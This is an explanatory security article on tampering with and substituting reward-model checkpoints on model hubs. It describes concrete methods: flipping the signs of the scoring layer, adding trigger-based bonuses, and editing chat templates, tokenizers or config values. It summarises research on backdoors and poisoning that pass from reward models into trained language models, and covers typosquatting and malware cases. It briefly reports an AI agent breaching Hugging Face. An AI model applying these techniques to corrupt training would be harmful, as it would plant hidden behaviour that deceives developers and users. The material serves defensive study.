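# Tampering with and substituting reward-model checkpoints on model hubs

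## What a reward-model checkpoint contains and how a training run fetches it

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the pair a numerical score. Developers use the score to train another network, the policy, which is a language model that learns to write answers with higher scores. Many teams download a reward model instead of training their own. They get it from a model hub, a public site that hosts the saved files of trained models, known as checkpoints. Hugging Face is the largest hub. An attacker can influence a team's training run by changing the files of a published checkpoint (tampering) or by leading the team to download a different checkpoint in its place (substitution).

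Large companies rely on such downloads too. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon language model whose last training stage before release took its rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model with about 8 billion parameters. The stage used 75,815 prompts and raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%.

### The score and how it steers training

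In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers train the reward model to agree with their picks. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model is meant to save human labour, because it can score far more answers than people could read. The policy then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

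Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. If two answers to the same prompt have the scores r₁ and r₂, the estimated probability that a person prefers the first is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. When Chang and colleagues scored two public datasets with the Skywork model, the answers people had preferred averaged 17.06 in one and −4.23 in the other, while the rejected answers averaged 12.08 and −8.41. A score of −4 is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, so anyone checking a download needs scores from a copy known to be good, or pairs of answers whose right order is clear.

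The training algorithm also uses differences between scores. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common choice, the policy generates several answers to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. Hugging Face's training library TRL generates eight answers per prompt by default, according to its manual page *GRPO Trainer*. By default, it also omits the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so no term in the objective pulls the policy back toward that model if the scores reward bad answers.

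Chang and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing by the standard deviation when one answer in a group of 16 succeeds and the rest fail equally. The successful answer gets a normalized reward of +3.75 whether its raw reward is higher by 1.0 or by 0.1. By the same arithmetic, a small bonus that an attacker has built into a reward model can count for as much as a large one when the other answers are nearly tied. Real reward models seldom produce exact ties, so in practice the bonus has to compete with the ordinary spread of scores.

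### What is in the repository

A hub keeps each model in a repository, a folder with a record of every change. The table lists the main files of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, another public reward model, as its developer, Skywork, hosted them on Hugging Face in early 2025.

| File | Size | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| `model-00001-of-00004.safetensors` and three more | 4.98 GB, 5.00 GB, 4.92 GB, 117 MB | the weights |
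| `model.safetensors.index.json` | 23.9 kB | a list of which weights are in which file |
| `config.json` | 1.06 kB | the architecture and the sizes of the layers |
| `tokenizer.json`, `special_tokens_map.json` | 9.09 MB, 340 bytes | the vocabulary and the rules for cutting text into tokens |
| `tokenizer_config.json` | 55.4 kB | tokenizer settings, often with the chat template |
| `README.md` | 12.1 kB | the model card: a description and sample loading code |

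The weights take up about 15 GB and are stored in safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and their description. The underlying chat model takes about 16 GB at the same precision. The difference is the large output layer that predicts the next word, which a reward model doesn't need. A very small layer replaces it, multiplying the network's 4,096 final values by 4,096 weights and adding up the products to get the score. At 16 bits per weight, this layer takes 8 kilobytes. Someone could reverse every ranking by flipping the sign of those weights, and the file's size, format and name would stay the same.

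The tokenizer and the chat template determine what text the network receives. A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into one string, with markers for who is speaking. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) explains that models in the safetensors format usually store it in `tokenizer_config.json` or in a separate file, `chat_template.jinja`. He found templates in circulation that added instructions to a chat model's input without showing them to the user. Editing a few words of a reward model's template could similarly change what the network scores without changing any weights.

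Some repositories also hold Python files, called remote code, for architectures that the standard library does not include. An entry in `config.json` points to these files, and the library runs them if the user has allowed it. The Skywork repository contains no remote code.

The example from here on is an invented repository, `lab-a/rm-8b`, where Lab A publishes a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Each parameter is stored in 16 bits (two bytes), so the weights take up 16 GB, split across four safetensors files of about 4 GB each. The repository also contains an index, a `config.json`, the tokenizer files and a chat template. A second team, with no ties to Lab A, wants to train its policy against this model.

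### One download, step by step

The download starts with a name in a training script. In TRL, the team can pass the string `lab-a/rm-8b` as the reward function, and according to Hugging Face, the library then loads the model with a single output and fetches the matching tokenizer automatically. The string therefore selects the weights, configuration, tokenizer and template, so the team is trusting its source, whether that is a paper, a tutorial, a colleague or an AI coding assistant.

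Next the hub finds the repository. The part of the name before the slash is the namespace, which is the account of a user or an organisation, and the part after it is the model. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) explain in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when a model moves to a new owner, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so old scripts keep working. They also found that once an owner deletes an account, anyone can register its name. The team is therefore trusting the hub's records and whoever holds the namespace `lab-a` today, who may not be the people who held it when the paper came out.

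Ownership of the hub itself can also change. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy the platform, which hosts more than 3 million models. The purchase is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

The hub then selects a version. A request can specify a revision, which is a branch, a tag or a commit hash (an identifier computed from the repository's contents and history at one point). Hugging Face's *Downloading files*, the manual page for the download functions, lists the revision as optional, and a request without one gets the newest state of the default branch, `main`. The sample code on Skywork's model card gives only the name. A team that copies this code is trusting everyone who can write to the repository at the moment of download, including anyone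 who has stolen an access token from Lab A. It is also trusting them not to make harmful changes later. In the largest campaign that Düzgün uncovered, the attacker first uploaded two chat models with a hidden program inside, then rewrote their templates days later so that the models' replies would include a request to run the program.

The team's machine then downloads the files. Those larger than a few megabytes can come from a content delivery network, a set of servers around the world that hold copies. Hugging Face stores each file under a name computed from its contents, so that these servers cannot deliver an outdated copy by mistake. This does not protect the team from the hub itself, because the hub supplies both the file and the name to check it against.

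The downloaded files go into a local cache, whose structure is described in Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*. By default, `lab-a/rm-8b` is stored in the folder `models--lab-a--rm-8b` under `~/.cache/huggingface/hub`. Inside it, the text file `refs/main` contains the hash of the commit that `main` pointed to at the last download. The folder `snapshots` has a subfolder for each downloaded commit, and `blobs` stores the actual files, each only once. When Lab A adds a commit, the next download through `main` updates the hash in `refs/main` and fetches only the files that changed. If the commit changes only the chat template, the library downloads a few kilobytes and keeps the existing 16 GB of weights, so a user would probably not notice. Two machines can run the same script a week apart and get different reward models. With the network off, the library uses the last version in the cache, so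 it can still load a bad version that has been removed from the hub. On a shared cluster, the team is also trusting everyone who can write to this folder.

In the last step, the library loads the model: it reads `config.json`, builds the network, fills in the weights and sets up the tokenizer. If the files are safetensors and remote code is off, the team is trusting only that the library's developers wrote a sound parser. If the weights are in pickle, Python's general format for saved objects, or if the team has allowed remote code, the publisher's code can run with all the permissions of the training job. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) bases its account of such attacks on the assumption that users generally trust well-known hubs and popular contributors and put convenience ahead of checks. The steps above make this assumption plausible, since the team typed one string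 and made none of these decisions knowingly.

### Two kinds of harm

A bad checkpoint can run code on the training machine or give wrong scores. The code does its damage within seconds of loading, and can copy credentials and training data or spread to other machines. Wrong scores take effect over thousands of training steps, while every file loads properly and no foreign program runs. The policy learns to write what the attacker's scores reward, either in all its answers or only when the input contains a chosen trigger, in which case the hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. Experiments on corrupted training signals have produced such backdoors. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites an experiment in which poisoned RLHF gave a model a universal jailbreak.

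An attacker who can run code at loading time can also overwrite the weights in memory or in the cache. Altering the numbers in a safetensors file, however, does not let an attacker run code. A chat template is a program, but as long as the engine that runs it keeps it confined, it can only change text, which for a reward model means changing scores.

Defences also differ in which of these harms they address. Safetensors, malware scanners and a ban on remote code are meant to stop hostile code, not altered scores. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* notes that safetensors blocks attacks through file loading but does nothing about malicious model behaviour. Testing the scores on known examples can reveal changes to them, but only after the files have loaded and any hostile code has had a chance to run. Finding the right repository, checking who controls the account, fixing the version,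 comparing file hashes and verifying signatures help against both harms, because they establish where the files came from or that nobody has changed them since. These checks can't show that Lab A's original was sound.

### Known cases

A brief search in December 2026, with one query of the web and one of research preprints, found no documented case of anyone tampering with a public reward model on a hub. The recorded incidents involve other kinds of model, and nearly all concern code.

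Zhao and colleagues monitored more than 705,000 models in 2024 and found 91 malicious ones, with payloads that opened remote access or stole browser passwords. In May 2026 a repository named `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` posed as an official OpenAI release by copying the real model card almost verbatim, according to PCrisk's *Hugging Face Pushed Infostealer Via Fake OpenAI Repository*. On 24 November a new account published a credential stealer disguised as a Llama chat model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day. Two days later Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total. The largest campaign used two "uncensored" chat models, and a second was meant to hijack coding agents.

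In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure and obtained several of its credentials. The attack could have reached every model on the hub at once. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

This record is fairly reassuring about malicious code in reward models, because scanners examine them along with everything else on the hub. It is much less reassuring about altered scores, because the scans checked for hostile programs and hidden instructions, and a reward model with a few thousand changed weights contains neither.

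## What altered scores do to the model being trained

Suppose the second team's policy is asked to code a login page and writes two answers, one secure and one with a security hole. Lab A's reward model scores them 2.1 and −0.4. The difference is 2.5, so the estimated probability that a person would prefer the secure code is σ(2.5) ≈ 0.92. If someone reverses the sign of the weights in the last layer, the scores become −2.1 and 0.4, and the estimate falls to σ(−2.5) ≈ 0.08.

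An attacker can also leave the scores alone except when the prompt contains a trigger, such as the name of a particular bank. The altered score is then

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b · t(x) · a(y),

where b is the size of a bonus, t(x) is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and a(y) is 1 if the answer is of the kind the attacker wants. The bonus has to depend on the answer as well as the prompt, because a bonus for every answer would cancel out. With a bonus of 4 for insecure code, the pair looks like this:

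| Reward model | Secure code | Insecure code | Estimated preference for the secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.1 | −0.4 | 0.92 |
| Signs reversed | −2.1 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Bonus, no trigger in the prompt | 2.1 | −0.4 | 0.92 |
| Bonus, trigger in the prompt | 2.1 | 3.6 | 0.18 |

### From a changed score to a changed policy

GRPO compares the answers in a group. Suppose the policy writes eight, with scores of 2.1, 1.8, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.4, and only the last contains insecure code. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation 0.82, so the insecure answer gets a normalized reward of −1.70 and training makes it less likely. The bonus raises its score to 3.6 and the mean to 1.5, so its normalized reward becomes +2.02. The best secure answer's normalized reward drops from +1.33 to +0.58. For the answer that scored 1.2, the normalized reward goes from slightly positive to slightly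 negative, so training now discourages it even though its score didn't change.

Over a long run the effect can be very large. Many teams subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the original ones. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early paper on RLHF, give the policy that such training would reach if it ran to its optimum:

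π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Here ρ is the starting model and β is the weight of the penalty. A bonus of b therefore multiplies the odds of the favoured answers by e^(b/β). With β = 0.1, which the paper used for one of its summarization tasks, a bonus of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000. If all answers otherwise score the same, a kind of answer the starting model writes once in 10,000 tries would become 69% of the output. Real runs fall short of this optimum. In one of the paper's tests, the policy was still well below it after 2 million sampled texts, though longer training closed most of the gap. The bonus can also only reinforce a favoured answer if the policy happens to write one during training.

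### The reversed reward of 2019

Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the reward while training a model to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. They had told their human raters to rate sexually explicit text very low. While reorganizing their code, they introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This change alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training pushed the model toward the lowest-rated text while keeping its output close to natural language. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, whatever the opening. The researchers were asleep during the run and didn't discover the problem until it had finished.

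Nobody had tampered with anything, so the episode is a natural experiment on what a reversed reward does. A reward model with a reversed last layer would give the trainer the same objective as in that episode, because the penalty is in the training code and a bad checkpoint doesn't change it. The trainer maximizes whatever number it receives, so the logged reward would probably look healthy, rising while the answers got worse.

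Teams that train without a KL penalty, which is the default for GRPO in TRL, might notice a reversed reward sooner. When Ziegler and colleagues replaced the penalty with a bonus for randomness on a mock sentiment task, the policy produced strings of repeated adverbs. A reversed reward is a crude attack in any case, because it damages every answer and anyone who reads a few will notice. An attacker can avoid this by altering scores only when a trigger is present.

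### Planting a backdoor through the reward model

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a trigger of this kind in *BadGPT*. Their threat model includes users who take both the reward model and the training algorithm from an attacker. The reward model was DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and the policy was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The task was to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned 10% of the preference data to teach the reward model to score false answers highly when the meaningless word "cf" was present, then used that reward model to train GPT-2.

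| | Reward model, clean | Reward model, backdoored | Policy, clean | Policy, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the trigger | 92.72% | 92.47% | 93.76% | 92.64% |
| Attack success with the trigger | – | 97.23% | – | 98.37% |

The reward model scored a quarter of a percentage point lower on ordinary reviews, too little to stand out in a normal evaluation. The policy learned the backdoor almost completely. For example, when asked for the "cf emotion" of a review that called a film terrible, it answered "positive".

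Shi and colleagues provide direct but limited evidence that a backdoor can pass from a reward model to a policy. They tested one pair of small models on one task with only two possible answers, so the policy could easily find the one the attacker wanted. The trigger also had to be in the prompts during reinforcement learning, which an attacker can arrange by supplying the training algorithm but not by replacing a checkpoint alone.

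### How much poisoned data it takes

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker in a weaker position, a person paid to label preference data. This annotator adds the word "SUDO" to some harmful requests and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The attacker wants the chat model to refuse such requests normally but comply whenever a prompt contains "SUDO". Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on a public dataset from Anthropic, using LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher.

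| Share of poisoned data | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

At 0.5%, or 212 conversations, the reward model did worse than chance on prompts with the trigger. A full reversal of the clean model would score 26.7%, so the reversal was nearly complete at 5%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall. Results were similar for the larger model and for six other triggers, including a single dollar sign.

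The policy was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO, and for both model sizes the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the data was poisoned, with two exceptions at 3%. A second pass over the prompts produced a weaker backdoor, and poisoning only conversations about murder produced one that worked mainly on that topic. They conclude that RLHF is surprisingly robust and that poisoning 5% of the data may be impractical for a real attacker.

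That conclusion holds for an annotator, who has to get false labels past the developer in a large dataset. But someone who replaces the finished checkpoint can train their own copy on data in which half the labels are false, or edit the weights directly, and the team that downloads the result never sees the preference data. The attacker can also make the bonus as large as they like.

Replacing the checkpoint removes only part of the obstacle, however. In this experiment, a higher poisoning rate made the reward model more confident in its wrong preferences. It also put more prompts with the trigger into the policy's training, because Rando and Tramèr assumed that developers reuse the same prompts in both stages. An attacker who replaces the checkpoint has full control over the reward model's preferences but can't add the trigger to the policy's prompts. If the team's own prompts never contain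 "SUDO", the policy never earns the bonus and doesn't learn the backdoor. The experiment didn't separate the two effects, so we don't know how much of the 5% threshold came from each. If the policy did need the trigger in 5% of its prompts, that would be about 3,800 of the 75,815 that Amazon used for Rufus-Air.

### Triggers that are already in the prompts

An attacker can get round this by picking a trigger that the team's prompts already contain, such as a common phrase, a programming language or a topic. *GREAT* (2025) takes a step towards this by studying RLHF backdoors triggered by a whole family of natural, emotional expressions instead of one fixed word. It also examines whether the backdoors respond to expressions that were not in the poisoned data.

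*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes an attack that targets a topic and needs no trigger word. The attacker runs a dishonest training platform or has altered an open-source one. When a user uploads preference data to make a language model less hateful, a classifier built into the platform finds the pairs that involve hate speech and swaps their "chosen" and "rejected" labels, and a reward model is then trained on the altered data. The platform works normally for users with unrelated tasks, which makes the tampering harder to detect.

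About a quarter of the 6,192 pairs in the experiment involved hate speech. When the platform flipped all of them, the accuracy of a DistilBERT reward model fell from 65.74% to 59.08%, and that of a small GPT-2 from 66.65% to 63.36%. When it flipped only a quarter of them, the GPT-2 model still reached 65.61%, a drop that a user would easily attribute to chance. Entezami and Naseh then trained three GPT-2 policies, of 117 to 762 million parameters, and scored their answers with the clean DistilBERT reward model. Policies trained on the corrupted scores generally did worse, although this varied with model size. The measurement is rough because the clean reward model was right only about two-thirds of the time.

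Someone who replaces a checkpoint could carry out the same attack without running a platform. The attacker doesn't need to plant a word in the prompts, because any team that trains for harmlessness will supply prompts on the topic anyway. This seems to me the most realistic attack in this section against a public reward model, though the evidence for it comes from very small policies.

### Evidence from larger models

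Work on larger policies since 2025 is only indirectly relevant because it changes something other than a reward model's checkpoint. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) attacked training in which a fixed rule checks the answers, for example whether a mathematics solution is correct. They did not change the rule but added 200 poisoned prompts, about 2% of the data. Each prompt combined a solvable problem with a harmful request and included worked examples showing that a refusal ends the answer before the solution. The policy therefore received no reward if it refused and could receive the full reward if it complied.

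The attack worked on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, 11.2% of answers to prompts with the trigger were harmful after training on clean mathematics data, compared with 64.3% after training on the mixture. Guo and colleagues also found that safety-trained models produce harmful answers if sampled often enough, and that reinforcement learning amplifies these rare answers. This partly answers the objection that a bonus can only reinforce what the policy already writes. However, the attacker here controls the prompts and not the scores, which is the reverse of an attack that replaces the reward model.

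*bi-GRPO* (2025) covers the case where the attacker controls both. One of its simpler variants scores an unsafe answer +3 and a safe answer −3 when the trigger is present, and reverses these scores when it is absent. The full method, which compares answers in pairs, succeeds in nearly 100% of attempts, while the simpler variants level off at lower success rates.

A backdoor may also survive later training with an honest reward. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes an agent model that learned a backdoor from poisoned examples and was then trained with GRPO on 200 clean tasks, with a reward only for completing the task. The paper concludes that such a reward gives no signal against the hidden behaviour as long as the agent can misbehave and still finish the task. If this carries over to backdoors learned from a bad reward model, a team that discovers one can't rely on further training with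 a good reward model to repair the policy.

Together, these results make it likely that a backdoored reward model could corrupt a modern policy if the trigger appears often enough in training, but none of them measures how often it must appear.

### Changing the score without changing the weights

All the attacks so far alter the reward model's weights or the data behind the training. But the number that reaches the trainer is the result of several steps:

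score = normalize(network(tokenizer(template(x, y))))

Only some frameworks include the last step, which rescales the network's output. Each step depends on files in the repository, so an attacker can alter the score without changing the weight files.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, show that changing only a chat model's template can make it give wrong answers. They added fewer than ten lines to the templates of 18 models from seven families. If the user's latest message contained a chosen phrase, the altered template inserted a hidden instruction at the start of the input. Otherwise, its output was identical to the original's. In one test, the phrase was "please answer precisely" and the instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the phrase was present. Without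 it, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the baseline on average. Llama 3.1 70B got almost every question wrong when the phrase was present, while the Qwen models still answered about a quarter correctly.

Fogel and colleagues tested no reward models, so applying their findings to them is an inference. Their attack relies on the model obeying the hidden instruction, but a reward model outputs a score rather than a reply, so inserting "give this answer a high score" might do little. But a reward model's template handles the answer as well as the prompt, so an attacker doesn't need the model to obey instructions. Whenever the trigger is present, the template could delete the flawed part of an answer, or replace it with better text, before the network processes it. It could also drop the answers entirely. All answers to a prompt would then score the same, and the model being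 trained with GRPO would learn nothing from them.

The damage would also last longer than it does in a chat model. Replacing a chat model's poisoned template fixes the model, because the template never changed its weights. But training a policy on scores from a reward model with a poisoned template changes the policy's weights, and those changes remain after the team deletes the reward model.

Even a harmless-looking edit to the end of the template can change the scores. The sample code in *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)*, a manual page for the open-source RLHF library OpenRLHF, takes the score from the last token of the input. If the template adds or leaves out a closing marker, the score comes from a different token than the one used in training. This could add noise to every score, and the team might conclude that the reward model isn't very good.

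The tokenizer's vocabulary file gives each piece of text a number, and the reward model receives only the numbers. If someone swaps the numbers of two words, the model processes each word as the other. With the names of two companies swapped, for instance, it would score praise for the first as praise for the second. The policy would still write normally because it has its own tokenizer. No experiment in the works above tests this, but the effect follows directly from how the files are used. Unlike tampering with a template, the swap needs no program logic that a reviewer might find suspicious.

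**Configuration.** An OpenRLHF reward model with 8 billion parameters, hosted on Hugging Face, has three additional entries in its `config.json`: a `mean` of about −0.97, a `std` of about 3.51 and a switch, `normalize_reward`, set to false. A smaller reward model based on Gemma 2 has the same entries with other values, and a third one, with a different architecture, has a similar set. The names suggest a standard rescaling:

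r_norm = (r − mean) / std

With the values from the first model, the scores 2.1 and −0.4 would become 0.87 and 0.16. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.71. GRPO's normalization would cancel this change. In PPO with a KL penalty, dividing by a larger number weakens the reward relative to the penalty, and dividing by a very small one makes the penalty almost irrelevant. A negative `std` makes no sense statistically, but if the code doesn't check for it, adding a minus sign to the text file would reverse every ranking, as the 2019 bug did. GRPO would not cancel that reversal.

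Editing `mean` or `std` changes the rewards only if the training framework uses those values to rescale scores. *Reward Model*, a manual page for another training library, Swift, describes using the network's raw outputs as rewards, and OpenRLHF's sample code for loading a finished reward model also shows no rescaling, so the edits would have no effect there. The OpenRLHF model's configuration also names the layer that produces the score `value_head`, whereas the sample code is written for a layer called `score`. When a loading library can't find a layer under the right name, it may create one with random weights and print only a warning. The team would then train on meaningless scores even without an attacker.

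## Telling the genuine repository from look-alikes

An attacker who wants a team to train on altered scores can download Lab A's reward model, change it and publish the result under a similar name from their own account, without needing access to Lab A's. Anyone who mistypes the name, copies the wrong one or picks the wrong search result gets the altered model, which loads like the real one.

Security researchers call this typosquatting, and software registries have dealt with it for years. *TypoSmart* (2025), which describes a system for detecting such names, cites a count of more than 250 packages that imitated popular JavaScript packages, and earlier research in which one such package drew hundreds of downloads.

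### Names that look right

A package on PyPI, the main Python registry, has a single name, such as `requests`, so two projects can't share it. Hugging Face puts a namespace before the model name, as in `lab-a/rm-8b`, and only people Lab A has authorised can upload to `lab-a`. But anyone can open another account and publish a model under it called `rm-8b`, the part of the name that people are most likely to remember.

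A look-alike namespace may differ from the genuine one by a single typo. EleutherAI is the research group that developed the language model GPT-J-6B. Dropping, replacing or adding one letter in its name, or swapping two neighbouring letters, gives 545 possible misspellings, counting only the 26 letters and ignoring capitals. Few organisations would register them all in advance. In many fonts, `Iab-a` with a capital I also looks the same as `lab-a` with a lowercase L.

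An account can also pose as an organisation without misspelling anything. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes an account called `facebook-llama` that imitated `meta-llama`, the official home of Meta's Llama models. Many users would find the name plausible because Meta used to be called Facebook. While scanning more than 500,000 models, the security company also found impostors of Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt and Ericsson. Several of the accounts it uncovered hosted malicious code. One account, `alshaya`, used the name of a retail group. A university lab with no account on the hub is exposed in the same way, because its exact name may still be free. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), by a security researcher who has used such models in authorised attacks on companies, gives confusion about organisations as the main reason the attacks are feasible.

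### PoisonGPT

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin changed one fact in GPT-J-6B with an algorithm called ROME, then uploaded the altered model to a new account called `EleuterAI`, a misspelling of EleutherAI. When a user asked who first set foot on the moon, the model answered Yuri Gagarin.

The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a toxic-language test, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin conclude that evaluations can hardly detect such edits. The ToxiGen result is weak evidence for this because the test has no questions about the moon landing, and one would have exposed the change. But a team can't test every fact and doesn't know which one an attacker has picked.

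Huynh and Hardouin considered the misspelled name easy to defend against because it works only if the user leaves out a letter. Hugging Face disabled the repository after they made the experiment public, and the pair moved the model to their company's account.

This is the most relevant of the known look-alikes for reward models, because the harm is in the weights and not in malicious code. The experiment did not apply ROME to a reward model. But the backdoored reward model that Shi and colleagues trained lost only a quarter of a percentage point in ordinary accuracy, so a small difference on a benchmark would not be reassuring for reward models either.

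### The fake OpenAI release

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal data in text. Its repository is `openai/privacy-filter`, according to The Hacker News (2026). Soon afterwards, an account called `Open-OSS` published a second repository named `privacy-filter`.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake repository that closely copied the original. Its model card even kept the link to OpenAI's real documentation, and differed only in telling users to run a script from the repository. The script first printed fake training output to look like a normal loader. A function whose name suggested a checksum test then downloaded a program that, on Windows, stole saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

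The fake model card linked to a genuine OpenAI document, which probably reassured people who clicked through. But anyone can link to OpenAI, so a link is evidence that a repository is genuine only when it leads there from the developer's own site.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found the malicious code on 7 May and reported it, and Hugging Face removed the repository. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 504 had usernames made of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only 10 fitted neither pattern. HiddenLayer considers the download and like counts almost certainly inflated. Some of the accounts that liked the repository also followed a user called `anthfu`, who had published six more repositories with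 a nearly identical script on 24 April.

A download count records requests for files, and a script can easily make thousands of those. A high place on the trending list then brings in real users, who see the numbers and assume that others have checked the model. Nobody outside Hugging Face can tell how many of the 244,000 downloads were real, so the figure doesn't show how many victims there were. A low count is equally poor evidence of a fake, because Lab A's genuine repository started at zero.

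### Fake Qwen2 models

The Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes a campaign that Pluto Security discovered in the autumn. The company found 31 malicious repositories in seven Hugging Face accounts. They posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a family of Chinese language models, and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors. The most popular, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, had 28,412 recorded downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. It contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner.

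Pluto Security warns against treating the number of downloads as the number of infected servers, but some infections were real. The company estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, and it saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts behind the first wave, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. When Antipov's report came out, Hugging Face had blocked `qwen2-tiny`, but a copy in another account was still online.

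The namespace `MENXIANGYU` does not resemble Qwen's, so anyone who read it had a reason to distrust the repository. The same is true of the namespace in `dtonala/DeepSeek-R2`, where Peles found another cryptocurrency miner (*Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner*). The file format was a second giveaway in that repository, because the weights were in PyTorch's own format and DeepSeek publishes its official models in safetensors.

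File sizes can also expose a fake. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an unrelated repository from March that had no real weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file. It was online for three days and had 108 downloads, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. Lab A's weights take up 16 GB, so the file list would be enough to rule out such a download. Checking file sizes doesn't help against a look-alike with altered scores, which needs a full set of weights to work.

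### How common look-alikes are

In work presented in June 2025, a team from Beijing University of Technology and Huazhong University of Science and Technology tried to count look-alikes systematically. It compared 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with the 100 most downloaded ones and identified 1,574 (about one in 650) as possible squatting. Of these, about 164 (10.4%) had suspicious or harmful traits. Among 127,011 organisation accounts, the team found 302 with squatting patterns, of which 14 or 15 (4.8%) showed clear malicious intent.

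The figure of 1,574 counts models whose names resemble a popular one, regardless of what their files contain. This probably explains why so few of them looked harmful. People who adapt a popular model often keep part of its name, so a legitimate adaptation can have a name close to the original's. The 1,574 models are therefore candidates for inspection, and the figure of 164 is a better guide to the actual threat.

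Both figures provide little evidence about reward models. The comparison would miss an imitation of `lab-a/rm-8b` unless Lab A's model was among the hub's 100 most downloaded models, which is unlikely for a specialised training tool. The hub has also roughly tripled in size since the study.

Any search for similar names depends on how it measures similarity. A common measure is the number of single characters that someone has to add, drop or replace to turn one name into the other. For the namespaces of three impostors, ignoring capitals, it gives these results:

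| Impostor | Genuine account | Characters to change |
|---|---|---|
| `EleuterAI` | `EleutherAI` | 1 |
| `Open-OSS` | `openai` | 4 |
| `facebook-llama` | `meta-llama` | 7 |

A filter for one or two wrong letters would catch only `EleuterAI`. The other two names mislead by their meaning: "OSS" is a common abbreviation for open-source software, and `Open-OSS` reads like a branch of OpenAI. Allowing up to seven wrong characters would catch them, but it would also match a huge number of unrelated short names.

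### Copies that nobody meant as a trap

Many repositories resemble another model's for innocent reasons. Someone may re-upload a model to keep it available, or compress it to fit on a smaller machine. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks Lab A's 16 GB model to about 4 GB. A team that downloads the compressed copy trusts both Lab A and the person who made the copy. That person may have used an outdated chat template by mistake, or may later lose control of their account.

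Compression also makes tampering harder to spot. A plain re-upload has the same weight files as the original, so the team can check it by comparing hashes. Compression changes the files, so the hashes no longer match, and rounding the weights shifts the scores a little. If rounding moves each score by up to 0.1, two answers that are less than 0.2 apart can change places. The team can't easily tell whether such differences come from rounding or from somebody's edits.

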